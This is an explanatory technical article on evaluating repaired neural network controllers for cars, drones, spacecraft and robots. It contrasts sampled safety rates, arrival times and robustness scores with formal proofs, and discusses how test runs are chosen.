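# Evaluating repaired neural network controllers: sampled safety rates and formal guarantees

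## Neural controllers, repair and the meaning of "safe"

A neural controller, often called a control policy in the literature, is a neural network that controls a physical system. It takes in the system's observed state, such as positions and speeds, and outputs a control action, such as a braking force or a turning angle. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results, or by imitation learning, in which it learns to copy a human driver or a slower conventional controller. Neither method guarantees safe behaviour. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, trained a network on joystick demonstrations to drive a small robot through a simulated hospital, and about 39% of the resulting trajectories led to collisions.

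Repair means changing a trained controller to remove its unsafe behaviour while preserving as much of its other behaviour as possible. To show that a repair worked, one can either run the new controller many times and count how often it stays safe, or prove that no starting state in a given set leads to harm. Papers often use the word "safe" for either result, although the two claims differ considerably.

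### A car that follows another

Adaptive cruise control is a common test problem. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a version of it as a running example. A front car drives along a single lane at constant speed, and a neural network sets the acceleration of the car behind. The rear car must never hit the front one. The network may also learn to save energy or to avoid falling behind.

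Two numbers describe the situation at time step $t$: the gap $p_t$ between the cars and their relative velocity $v_t$, which is negative while the gap is closing. Together they form the state, $x_t = (p_t, v_t)$. The controller $\pi$ turns the state into an action, $a_t = \pi(x_t)$, here a relative acceleration, with positive values when the rear car brakes. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use steps of $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds and hold the action constant within each step, so ordinary mechanics gives the next state:

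$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_t(\Delta t)^2, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t.$$

For another machine, a different function $f$ replaces these equations, and the next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$. Each action changes the state that the controller receives next, so the controller and the car form a closed loop in which an error at one step affects all later steps. A run (also called a rollout, trace or trajectory) is one execution of the closed loop from one start state.

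A safety claim needs an initial set $X_0$, the start states it covers, and an unsafe set $U$, the states the system must never enter. For the two cars, $U$ contains every state with $p \le 0$. The claim also needs a horizon $H$, the number of steps over which it holds. Teuber and colleagues object to proofs with short horizons because the safety of a cruise controller cannot depend on the length of the trip. Some tasks add a goal, a set of states the run should reach, such as the docking point for a spacecraft. Kresse and colleagues treat a run that enters the goal safely as finished, so their claim does not cover what the spacecraft does after docking.

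### Why the last action may be the wrong one to correct

Suppose the rear car can brake at 5 m/s² at most and is closing on the front car at 20 m/s. It needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 40$ metres to shed that speed. In general, a closing car can still avoid a collision only if

$$p > \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the hardest available braking. Now let the gap be 45 metres and let the controller coast. After two steps the gap is 41 metres, and full braking would still leave a metre to spare. After a third step of coasting the gap is 39 metres, and nothing helps any more. Even if the controller brakes as hard as it can from then on, the cars touch about 3.4 seconds later. Some 34 actions separate the fatal one from the crash, and every one of them was the best available. A repair method that looks at the collision and corrects the action just before it would be correcting something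 that was already right.

Kresse and colleagues call the states from which a violation is unavoidable the losing set. For two cars in a lane, the simple formula above gives this set. (Their benchmark allows braking at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity and more than any real car can achieve. This shrinks the 40 metres to 2 but leaves the geometry unchanged.) For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can compute the losing set exactly. Their repair procedure therefore works backwards. It starts from a region where a safety proof fails and searches for other actions that would avoid a violation. If none exist, it moves one step earlier and searches again. The same difficulty arises when planning forwards in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), where the backup controller plans several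 steps ahead but may have no available plan that avoids a violation, according to its model.

No controller is safe from a start inside the losing set, so a safety claim about every start in $X_0$ can hold only if $X_0$ excludes that set. Kresse and colleagues chose an initial set outside it. Their set covers about 96% of the closing states from which braking still works, up to a maximum gap.

### Two families of repair

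Papers classify repair methods differently. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on making networks unlearn data, puts methods that modify selected weights in their own category. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, also count shields as repair methods, though shields override the network's output during operation without changing the network. For testing, it is more useful to distinguish repairs that can change the controller's behaviour everywhere from those that can change it only in a chosen region.

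Retraining can change the network's behavior in every state. The engineer collects runs that fail or nearly fail, works out better actions for the states in them, and trains the network further on those states and actions. Zhou and colleagues pair the network with a slower safety controller that takes over when it predicts a violation. They use its interventions as new training examples and repeat the process until the interventions stop. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a monitor to flag dangerous states during runs and add them to the training data. Majd and colleagues add explicit safety constraints to the training and stop only when every training sample satisfies them. This stopping rule is stricter, but it still ensures safety only for those samples.

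The second family keeps the original controller and corrects it only where someone has found a fault. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, repair networks that are linear on each of many pieces of the input space by attaching a small patch network for each faulty region. They prove that, with a suitable setting, the output does not change on any piece that the patch region does not touch, and that a later patch does not undo an earlier one. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells with one action per cell. Their method derives constraints on future behaviour from the failed proof, and a solver then looks for new actions that meet all the constraints while staying close to the old ones. The controller remains identical outside the changed cells. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026),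 in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, apply a similar idea when a new obstacle appears after deployment. They draw a box around the obstacle and change the controller, if at all, only inside the box.

Retraining can cause regressions, where a start state that was safe before the repair becomes unsafe after it. This happens because one set of weights produces the actions for all states. An adjustment that makes the car brake harder in a failing state also changes the output in other states, and if the training data come only from failing runs, nothing in the training penalises those changes. Lu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that fails to reach its patient only when it starts in the kitchen. After retraining, it copes with the kitchen but drives dangerously in the bedroom. In their experiments with an underwater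 vehicle, some retrained controllers could no longer be proved safe in the corner of the initial set farthest from the original failures. Keeping the change in the weights small does not rule out regressions, since a small change can be enough to make a run unsafe if it was only just safe before.

Regressions are a known problem for neural networks generally. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a repair tool run ten times under each of 66 settings on a network trained on images of cars. The tool found a repair without regressions, which according to the report earlier studies had not achieved.

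Local patches avoid this mechanism but can still cause regressions. A run that starts far from the patched region of the state space may pass through it, leave on a different course and reach states that the old controller never reached. For this reason, Kresse and colleagues repeat their safety analysis from the earliest time step that a patch could affect, and Lv and colleagues check the crossings into and out of their box.

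### Every start, or a fraction of starts

To estimate a run safety rate, a tester picks a probability distribution $D$ over the initial set, draws some starts from it, runs the closed loop from each for $H$ steps and reports the fraction of runs that never entered the unsafe set. The fraction estimates

$$\Pr_{x_0 \sim D}\big(x_t \notin U \text{ for all } t \le H\big).$$

A safety proof establishes a different statement:

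$$\text{for every } x_0 \in X_0, \quad x_t \notin U \text{ for all } t \le H.$$

Only the first sense of safety involves the distribution $D$. Yu and colleagues define safety in the second sense, for every initial state and with no time limit. Zhou and colleagues use a distribution of initial states, and they infer that the network is safe "with high probability" when their safety controller no longer intervenes in the sampled runs.

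The choice of $D$ can greatly change the safety rate. For example, suppose a cruise controller crashes only from a thin strip of starts just outside the losing set, where it brakes slightly too late. If the strip makes up 1% of the initial set, uniform sampling gives a safety rate of about 99%. If the tester instead draws half of the starts from the strip, the same controller has a safety rate of about 50%, and each figure is correct for its own $D$.

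Even a true safety probability of 1 is weaker than a proof of safety. Suppose a controller crashes from every start at which the two cars have exactly the same speed, and from no other. These starts form a line in the plane of gaps and relative speeds. A line has no area, so under a uniform distribution they have probability zero. The probability of a safe run is then 1, yet the controller is unsafe from infinitely many starts. Such starts also matter in practice, because a car that has settled in behind another is travelling at the same speed.

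How much this matters depends on the system. If the closed loop responds continuously to the start state, and the unsafe set contains none of its own boundary, then every unsafe start is surrounded by other unsafe starts. A distribution that gives some weight to every part of the initial set will give them a positive probability. The cruise control problem above does not meet the second condition, because a gap of exactly zero counts as a crash. Controllers that jump between actions at cell borders may not meet the first. In practice, the more common worry is probably a set of unsafe starts with a positive but tiny probability, which a thousand test runs would very likely miss.

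A proof holds only for the written function $f$, which a real car may not follow. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove that a car on a highway lane avoids collisions if its reaction time and braking power stay within stated bounds. They also found that the simulator supplied with the problem did not match the written specification.

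Nor does a failed proof show that a controller is unsafe. Many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach and possibly others that it cannot. For the two cars the set might be a box, with a range of gaps and a range of closing speeds. Suppose that in every real run the cars with short gaps have already braked and are closing slowly. The box still contains the combination of the shortest gap and the highest closing speed, which no run ever reaches, and from that corner the verifier finds a collision. Lu and colleagues accordingly sort small regions of the initial set into three groups:

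- regions that the verifier has proved safe;
- regions that it could not prove safe, but where 100 sampled starts produced no failure;
- regions where at least one sampled start failed.

The status of the middle group is unknown. A single failing run, however, disproves the claim that every start in its region is safe.

### When nobody has the equations

A barrier certificate can prove safety without tracking sets of states through time. It is a function of the state that is at most zero on every initial state and positive on every unsafe state. A further condition ensures that no step of the closed loop takes the function from a value at most zero to a positive one. If these conditions hold everywhere they are required to, no run from an initial state can reach an unsafe state.

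Checking such conditions at every state normally requires the system's equations, which engineers do not always have. Yu and colleagues define a black-box setting in which engineers know the possible states, the possible actions and the unsafe set, and can run the system, but do not know the function $f$. They state that nobody can guarantee correctness in this setting without further assumptions about $f$. This is because any finite collection of runs is compatible with many different functions, including some that produce a crash from a start nobody tried. A known limit on how much a small change in the current state can alter the next one would help, because a check at one state could then cover a small neighbourhood around it. Without such a limit, testing can still find faults and guide repairs. Yu and colleagues alternate monitoring and retraining until the monitor finds no more violations,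 then count the controller as repaired on the evidence of the monitored runs.

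## Safety rates and times to target in simulated runs

Once their monitor finds no more violations, Yu and colleagues run the repaired controller again from new starting states and report a "safety rate". Most repair papers do something similar, but the phrase has two meanings, and the same controller can score 99% under one and 0% under the other.

Suppose a tester runs the closed loop from $N$ starts and observes the state $M$ times in each run. Let $x_t^{(i)}$ be the state at observation $t$ of run $i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The run safety rate is the fraction of runs that never enter the unsafe set $U$:

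$$R_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[x_t^{(i)} \notin U \text{ for all } t\big].$$

The time safety rate is the fraction of observed time that the system spends outside $U$:

$$R_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[x_t^{(i)} \notin U\big].$$

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, use "safety rate" for the fraction of runs and "steadiness" for the share of time. Yu and colleagues, following Qin, Sun and Fan (2022) in *SABLAS*, use "safety rate" for the share of time. Majd and colleagues report a share of safe samples and call it "efficacy". *GCBF+* (2024), a paper on controlling many robots at once, defines the safety rate in a third way, as the fraction of robots that never collide. If 15 of 100 robots collide during a run, the rate for that run is 85%, even though the run as a whole was not collision-free.

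On the same runs, the time safety rate is always at least as high as the run safety rate. A safe run adds the same amount to both, but an unsafe run adds only to the time safety rate, for any time it spends outside $U$.

Which fraction matters depends on the harm. If the fuel mixture in an engine drifts out of range, the damage plausibly grows with the time it stays there, so a share of time is a sensible measure. It is less suitable for collisions between drones, because two seconds of contact are not twice as bad as one, and a real flight would probably be over after a collision. A time safety rate for collisions also depends on whether the simulator stops a run at first contact, since any safe time after the collision counts only if the run continues.

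The run safety rate has its own weakness, because it depends on the length of the runs. If failures come at a constant rate and 99% of 50-second runs are safe, only about 48.5% of one-hour runs would be safe ($0.99^{72}$). A run that ends just before a crash also counts as safe, even if the car is already in the losing set.

### Six controllers and three ways to repair them

Lyu and colleagues repaired six neural controllers, two for each of three systems modelled in Simulink, an industry-standard simulation program. The first system is a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead and stay under a set speed for 50 seconds. The second must keep an engine's air-to-fuel ratio within 15% of a reference value for 30 seconds. The third must keep the water level in a tank close to a target during three one-second windows. An outside signal, such as the front car's acceleration, varies from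 run to run.

For each controller, Lyu and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs for retraining and another 1,000 for testing. Before repair, the run safety rates on the retraining runs ranged from 82.0% to 98.1%. For each unsafe run, a search algorithm looked for a replacement stretch of control signal that would have kept the run safe while staying close to the original. Because these aims conflict, the search returns a set of candidates, and they tried three rules for choosing one: take the candidate that only just met the safety requirement, the safe candidate closest to the original signal, or a random safe candidate. They then retrained the network on the corrected runs. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 test runs that were safe.

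| Controller | Before repair | Just safe enough | Closest to original | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Every controller improved under at least one rule, and the best rule for each added between 0.4 and 14.2 percentage points to its safety rate. But six of the 18 repairs made the controller less safe, two under each rule. Picking the best of three results after the fact probably inflates these gains only slightly, because for all six controllers the rule that did best on the test runs had also done best on the retraining runs. An engineer could therefore have chosen it without looking at the test runs.

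The first cruise controller had the worst result, with safe test runs falling from 974 to 760 after the repair. Both versions ran on the same 1,000 input signals, so at least 214 previously safe runs became unsafe. That number is higher if the repair also fixed any of the 26 original failures.

Comparing safety rates shows only the net effect of a repair. Under two of the three rules, the second water tank controller went from 977 safe runs to 978. The repair may have fixed one run and broken none, or it may have fixed all 23 failures and caused 22 new ones. To tell these apart, a tester needs to match the runs from before and after the repair and count how many were safe both times, how many the repair fixed, how many it broke and how many stayed unsafe.

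### The delivery drone

Yu and colleagues took their main task from Qin and colleagues' software. A drone must deliver a parcel in a simulated city without colliding with any of 1,024 other drones, which fly along fixed routes. The drone's state consists of eight numbers: three for position, three for velocity and two for tilt. The controller receives this state and the states of the eight nearest drones, then sets the vertical thrust and the angular acceleration of each tilt angle.

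The starting controller came with a barrier certificate, a second neural network trained alongside it. Yu and colleagues reverse the signs used earlier, so their function $B$ should be negative on unsafe states and at least zero on initial ones. The remaining condition applies wherever $B(x) \ge 0$:

$$\dot{B}(x) + B(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. This allows $B$ to fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. Training penalises both networks for breaking these conditions at sampled states, which does not ensure that the conditions hold anywhere else.

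The repair starts with 1,000 runs from random initial states. Each has 1,200 observations, 0.1 seconds apart. Yu and colleagues compare three monitors for picking out new training states:

- A simple monitor flags a state only if it lies in the unsafe set.
- A certificate monitor also flags states where $B$ breaks one of its conditions. Without the system's equations it cannot compute $\dot{B}$ exactly, so it uses the change in $B$ between two consecutive observations.
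- A predictive monitor estimates how soon the drone could reach an unsafe state or break a condition on $B$, given a limit on its acceleration. It compares these estimates with three thresholds that the user sets.

The states that the certificate and predictive monitors flag are used to retrain the controller and the certificate together. The results below are averages over 50 further runs. All three percentages are shares of time.

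| Controller | Violations found by monitor | Outside unsafe set | $B \ge 0$ | Condition on $\dot{B}$ holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Simple monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor (0, 0, −1) | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| Predictive monitor (0, 1, −5) | 355 | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% |
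| Predictive monitor (2, 2, 0) | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

Unsafe time fell from 6.01% to 3.39% with the simple monitor and to 0.87% with the certificate monitor. Qin and colleagues have a measure for such comparisons, the relative safety rate. If one controller is safe for a share $\alpha_1$ of the time and a reference controller for a share $\alpha_2$, it is

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}{1 - \alpha_2},$$

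the fraction of the reference controller's unsafe time that the other controller avoids. With the unrepaired drone as the reference, $\beta$ is about 0.44 for the simple monitor and 0.86 for the certificate monitor. The four repairs that used the certificate lie within half a percentage point of each other, which is probably too close to rank them on 50 runs each.

The certificate monitor achieved better results than the simple monitor while reporting fewer violations, and the predictive monitor came close to the certificate monitor with only 146 reported violations. This suggests that the choice of training states matters more than their number, which fits the braking car example.

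Yu and colleagues read the rise from 87.03% to 100.00% in one certificate column as the rate at which the certificate's safety condition holds. But that condition requires $B$ to be negative on unsafe states, and the repaired drone was still in such states 0.87% of the time. If $B$ was at least zero for practically the whole test, it had the wrong sign on nearly every unsafe state the drone visited. A function that is positive everywhere would also score 100% in this column without proving anything about safety. The condition on $\dot{B}$ also still failed about 9% of the time. On these figures, the repaired function is better than the old one in some respects but is not a valid barrier certificate.

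Yu and colleagues write that their method provides "no guarantees on the correctness of repaired policies", and that a repaired controller could in principle perform worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that start with a safety rate of at least 90%.

They also tested a ship that travels along a river among 32 others. Its controller was already safe close to 100% of the time, so they retrained only the certificate. After one round with 15,000 monitored runs and another with 20,000, the certificate broke its conditions much less often. They also plotted the predictive monitor's estimates along one drone run and one ship run. The estimated time until $B$ would turn negative reached zero before the estimated time until a collision did, so this monitor might also serve as an early warning during operation.

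### From shares of time to numbers of runs

Anyone who wants to fly the drone would want to know how many deliveries end without a collision, but a time safety rate of 99.13% is compatible with almost any number. Suppose that each of the 50 test runs had 1,200 observations, as the monitored runs did. Then about 522 of the 60,000 observations, or 0.87%, were unsafe. If all of them were in a single run, in which the drone overlapped with others for 52 seconds, the other 49 runs were safe and the run safety rate was 98%. If they were spread evenly across the runs, each run had ten or eleven unsafe observations, about one second's worth, and no run was safe.

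In general, if $k$ observations are unsafe among $N$ runs of $M$ observations each, then

$$\left\lceil \frac{k}{M} \right\rceil \;\le\; \text{number of unsafe runs} \;\le\; \min(k, N),$$

where the brackets on the left mean rounding up. Before the repair, about 3,606 observations were unsafe. Three runs have room for only 3,600, so at least four of the 50 runs were unsafe and the run safety rate was at most 92%. After the repair it was at most 98%. The lower limit is zero in both cases. The published figures are even compatible with a repair that made the run safety rate worse, by replacing four very long collisions with 50 short ones. That seems unlikely, but nothing in the table rules it out.

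The numbers of reported violations do not resolve this either. If they are numbers of states, they look far too small, because a controller that is unsafe 6% of the time should produce about 72,000 unsafe states in 1,000 monitored runs, and the simple monitor reported 878. If they are numbers of runs, then 878 of the 1,000 runs under the original controller included a collision, and its run safety rate was about 12%. But the certificate monitor flags every collision that the simple monitor flags, so on the same controller it should have found roughly as many unsafe runs or more, and it reported only 548. Reporting the number of collision-free runs would have answered the question.

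### Time to target and the runs that never arrive

The time to target of a run is the number of steps until it first enters the goal. Repair often lengthens it. In one task from Zhou and colleagues, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed limit at the top. The original controller took 83.8 steps on average over 1,000 runs, but the car arrived too fast. Plain retraining on a safety controller's interventions raised the average to 89.3 steps. A second repair method, which also kept the car's path close to the original one, raised it to 84.9.

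Repair can also shorten the time to target. Zhou and colleagues simulated a car that hits a slippery patch on a roundabout. The original controller let the car slide out of its lane and finished in 420 steps, while the more careful repair brought it back into the lane and finished in 413. A controller produced by plain retraining took 440 steps, and the original network with the safety controller still on took 454.

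Yu and colleagues also report a gain in speed from a separate experiment. They started from the controller and barrier certificate that Qin and colleagues had published and added a Lyapunov function, a kind of certificate whose value should fall steadily until the system reaches its goal. They then repaired the controller and certificates using 10,000 monitored runs per round. Over 50 random runs, the repaired drone had a higher safety rate and reached its target in fewer steps on average. They show this in a graph and do not explain how the average counts runs that never reach the target. The experiment also started from a different controller, so it does not measure the speed of the controllers in the table above.

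Average time to target can make a repaired controller look worse if the average leaves out runs that never arrive. Suppose a tester runs a controller from the same ten starts before and after a repair. Before the repair, eight runs reach the target in 100 steps each and two crash. After it, the same eight still take 100 steps, and the other two reach the target in 200. The average rises from 100 to 120 steps, even though the repair prevented both crashes and slowed none of the other runs.

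| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs that arrive | 100 | 120 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 300 steps | 140 | 120 |
| Share of runs that arrive | 80% | 100% |
| Mean over starts from which both versions arrive | 100 | 100 |

By the first measure, the repair made the controller 20% slower, although no run got slower and two crashes disappeared. The mean over arrivals rose because it now included the two most difficult starts, which had crashed before the repair. For the same reason, a bad controller can look fast if it crashes on all the long routes, because its average then covers only the short ones.

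A common remedy is a capped mean, in which every failed run counts as some fixed number of steps $C$, for example the time limit. If a share $p$ of runs arrives and those runs take $\bar{T}$ steps on average, the capped mean is

$$\bar{T}_C = p\,\bar{T} + (1-p)\,C.$$

For the unrepaired controller this is $80 + 0.2\,C$, against 120 after the repair. The repaired controller does better for any $C$ above 200, which is also the time of the slowest arrival, so every sensible cap favors the repair in this example. However, the size of the improvement depends on the cap, rising from 20 steps with a cap of 300 to 160 steps with a cap of 1,000. In less clear-cut cases, the cap can determine which controller looks better. Using a cap also treats a crash as a late delivery, and no number of steps is obviously the right penalty for a crash.

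An arrival curve avoids the choice of a cap. For each step $t$, it gives the fraction $F(t)$ of runs that have arrived safely by then. In the example, both curves jump from 0 to 80% at step 100. The curve for the old controller stays there for good, while the curve for the repaired one rises to 100% at step 200. The repaired controller is never behind, so it is at least as good for every possible deadline. The capped mean is the area above the curve up to the cap:

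$$\bar{T}_C = \sum_{t=0}^{C-1}\big(1 - F(t)\big).$$

Before the repair, this gives 100 steps at full height plus 200 steps at a height of 0.2, or 140 in all. The capped mean for any cap can therefore be computed from the curve. If two curves cross, one controller is better for short deadlines and the other for long ones, but a single average would not show this. A run that hits the time limit might have arrived later, so its curve is unknown beyond that point, whereas a crashed run has to count as never arriving.

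The simplest remedy is to report the arrival rate next to the mean time for the runs that arrived, which gives 80% and 100 steps before the repair and 100% and 120 steps after it. Readers can then see that the averages cover different sets of runs, though they have to weigh the two numbers themselves. If both controllers ran from the same starting points, the last row of the table also shows that the repair slowed down none of the runs that had already worked.

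### A controller that stands still

A car that never moves will never hit the car in front, so a high safety rate alone is weak evidence that a controller is good. (Standing still can be unsafe in other settings, such as in the path of another drone.) Less extreme versions of this problem occur in real experiments. Qin and colleagues compared their method with three reinforcement learning methods that penalise unsafe states. Some of the controllers trained with those three methods tended to brake when the drone or ship was about to hit another vehicle, and they often failed to reach the goal in time. Safety and task completion conflicted for all three methods.

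Majd and colleagues tested each controller for the simulated hospital robot in 200 runs. The original controller reached its goal in 68.7% of runs, and 74.4% of its samples were safe. After repair, it reached its goal in 98.1% of runs, and 97.8% of its samples were safe. They also trained controllers with two reinforcement learning methods that include safety constraints, allowing three hours of simulation. One of these controllers had 99.3% safe samples, more than the repaired controller, but reached its goal in only 74.4% of runs.

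More simulation can reduce this trade-off. With 25 hours instead of three, the same reinforcement learning method reached 96.8% arrivals and 99.7% safe samples. The repair method of Majd and colleagues has a different weakness: it relies on a second network that predicts collisions. When they made this network less accurate, the share of safe samples stayed above 94%, but the arrival rate fell below 90% once the accuracy dropped under 96%, a decline that a tester tracking only safety would have missed.

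Controllers can also bring robots to their goals without keeping them safe. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) describes a test with obstacles in which a reinforcement learning method brought a very high share of robots to their goals, but with a safety rate close to zero. The paper recommends a success rate, the fraction of robots that both stay safe and reach their goals. For its own method, the safety rate never fell below 99.12% in one series of tests, but the success rate dropped to 84% with 128 robots, so about 15% of the robots in that case stayed safe but did not reach their goals.

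The success rate has to count only runs that are both safe and reach the target. If 90% of runs are safe and 90% arrive, the success rate can be anything from 80% to 90%, depending on how many runs fail both ways. *GCBF+* gives all three rates, which is better than giving only the success rate, because a success rate of 84% could mean that 16% of the robots crashed or that 16% stopped safely short of their goals. Tests should probably report at least the run safety rate, arrival rate, success rate and times to target, unless there is a proof that every run reaches its goal.

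A repair can damage aspects of performance other than speed. Lyu and colleagues also measured the distance the car covered, how abruptly its acceleration changed and how closely the engine kept to its target ratio. Most of these measures changed little after repair, but one of the fuel controllers became less accurate as it became safer.

### Rewards and robustness scores

Reinforcement learning already scores each run by its total reward, and many papers report the average reward beside the safety rate. This is a useful check that a repair has not ruined the controller. When Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers, the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

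Reward is a poor substitute for a safety rate because it combines several goals, using weights that the designer chose for training. Kresse and colleagues tested four controllers for docking a spacecraft, with 1,000 runs each starting from a circle 130 metres out. The controller with the highest mean reward before repair, 3.096, had the lowest run safety rate, 95.2%. Another was safe in all 1,000 runs and had a mean reward of 3.066. The difference between these rewards is less than half the reported spread of about 0.07 for each controller, so the two are nearly indistinguishable by reward alone.

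A robustness score adds something that neither fraction contains, namely how close a safe run came to being unsafe. Lyu and colleagues use it to guide their search for corrections. If the gap $d_t$ to the front car must always stay above 5 metres, the score of a run is its smallest margin:

$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 5).$$

A negative score means the run broke the requirement, and its size shows by how much. Two controllers may both have a run safety rate of 100% over 1,000 runs, even though the smallest margin is 10 centimetres for one and 7 metres for the other. Most engineers would trust the second more, since a slightly wet road could use up a 10-centimetre margin.

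Robustness scores are harder to interpret when a requirement has several parts. The cruise controllers of Lyu and colleagues must keep a minimum gap and stay under a maximum speed, and the score is the smaller of the two margins. A run with 8 metres and 1 m/s to spare scores 1, but the same run scores 3.6 if speed is measured in kilometres per hour. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same units and scaling.

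Average robustness scores can also mislead. If nine runs score 10 and one scores −5, the mean is 8.5 even though one run was unsafe. The lowest score and the number of negative scores are more informative.

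## How test runs are chosen

Safety rates, arrival times and robustness scores all depend on which runs the tester makes. One docking controller that Kresse and colleagues tested was safe in 96.0% of runs from one set of starting states and in 75.9% of runs from another. Some ways of choosing runs let the tester estimate how often a controller fails, while others are designed only to find a failure as fast as possible.

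### Where the runs start

The simplest design draws starts uniformly from the initial set. The fraction of safe runs then estimates the fraction of the set's volume from which the controller is safe, which may poorly reflect how people use the machine. The estimate also depends on the coordinates used. If a tester draws closing speeds uniformly between 0 and 30 m/s, half of the starts are above 15 m/s. If the tester instead draws stopping distances uniformly over the same range of speeds, three quarters of the starts are above 15 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

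To estimate how often the controller will fail in service, the tester has to sample starting situations as frequently as they would occur in service, for example by drawing them from recorded traffic. Rare situations hardly appear in such recordings. If the old controller was driving when the recordings were made, they also reflect how it drove, and a repaired controller may get into different situations.

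A grid places starts at regular intervals, so it leaves no large part of the initial set untested, but a strip of unsafe starts narrower than the spacing can fall between the points. Grids also become too large to test as the number of state variables grows. In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) divided each of a car's four state variables into four intervals, giving 256 cells. The same grid for their quadrotor, with twelve variables, would have about 17 million cells, so they left it out. Sobol points are a compromise, since they fill a space more evenly than random draws and the tester can choose any number of them. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from their own practice, uses them for its test starts because they give a less noisy estimate of the average success rate.

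Sampling by region lets a tester study a dangerous corner closely without distorting the overall rate. The tester divides the initial set into regions, runs a chosen number of tests in each, and weights the results by how common each region is:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{k} w_k \hat{R}_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the probability that a start falls in region $k$ and $\hat{R}_k$ is the fraction of safe runs there. Here is an example with 1,000 runs:

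| Region | Share of starts in use | Test runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gaps | 90% | 400 | 400 |
| Medium gaps | 9% | 300 | 294 |
| Near the losing set | 1% | 300 | 180 |

The weighted safety rate is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.09 \cdot 0.98 + 0.01 \cdot 0.6 = 99.42\%$. Dividing the 874 safe runs by 1,000 would give 87.4%, which is skewed by the tester's choice of regions. If the three regional rates are right, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for 1,000 ordinary random starts. But that gain in precision depends on the long gaps being completely safe. A failure rate of 0.1% there would double the standard error, and 400 runs would show no failures about two times in three.

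### Wind, noise and other drivers

A start state determines the whole run only if nothing random happens afterwards. Usually, though, wind pushes the drone, a sensor misreads the gap, or the front car brakes. The test input is then a start state plus a sequence of disturbances $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, one for each time step. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* notes that a model of how likely each sequence is can come from experts or from recorded data. The accuracy of a failure rate depends on this model. For example, if the model treats gusts as independent when real gusts come in clusters, it will probably greatly underestimate the probability of long pushes in one direction.

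Sensor noise needs separate treatment because it changes the controller's input but not the physical state. A JuliaCon talk (2025) gave the example of two aircraft on a collision course that crash because a series of observation errors misleads the avoidance controller. Testing with only perfect readings would miss this failure from every initial state. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) accordingly defines a robot's true success rate over a joint distribution of initial states and initial observations.

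Other agents are harder to model because they react. A tester can replay recorded traffic, which is realistic until the controller does something that the original driver did not. If the repaired car brakes earlier, a recorded car behind it may drive into it, because the recorded car cannot react. Simulated drivers that respond to the controlled car avoid this problem, but the safety rate then depends on how well their reactions are modelled.

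### Keeping the test apart from the repair

Suppose a controller fails from 60 of 1,000 sampled starts, and an engineer repairs it with a lookup table that stores a safe sequence of actions for exactly those 60. The new controller is safe from all 1,000 starts but behaves exactly as before from any other start. Retraining is less extreme, but it also fits the network to particular states. Clavière and colleagues warn that a network trained only on the latest counterexamples is likely to overfit to them, so they add the new examples to all the earlier training data.

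Lyu and colleagues tested their repairs on 1,000 runs that they had not used for retraining. This split works only if the test runs do not influence the repair in other ways. If an engineer makes 20 repairs, each with a true safety rate of 95%, and tests each on 1,000 independent runs, the best one will score about 96.3% on average through luck alone. The engineer can still choose that repair, but needs fresh runs to measure its safety rate. For one task, *Mulligan* drew the test starts after the last round of data collection and kept them separate from every start used for collection or earlier tests. Old counterexamples are still worth rerunning to check that the repair fixed the known faults, but their results should be reported separately.

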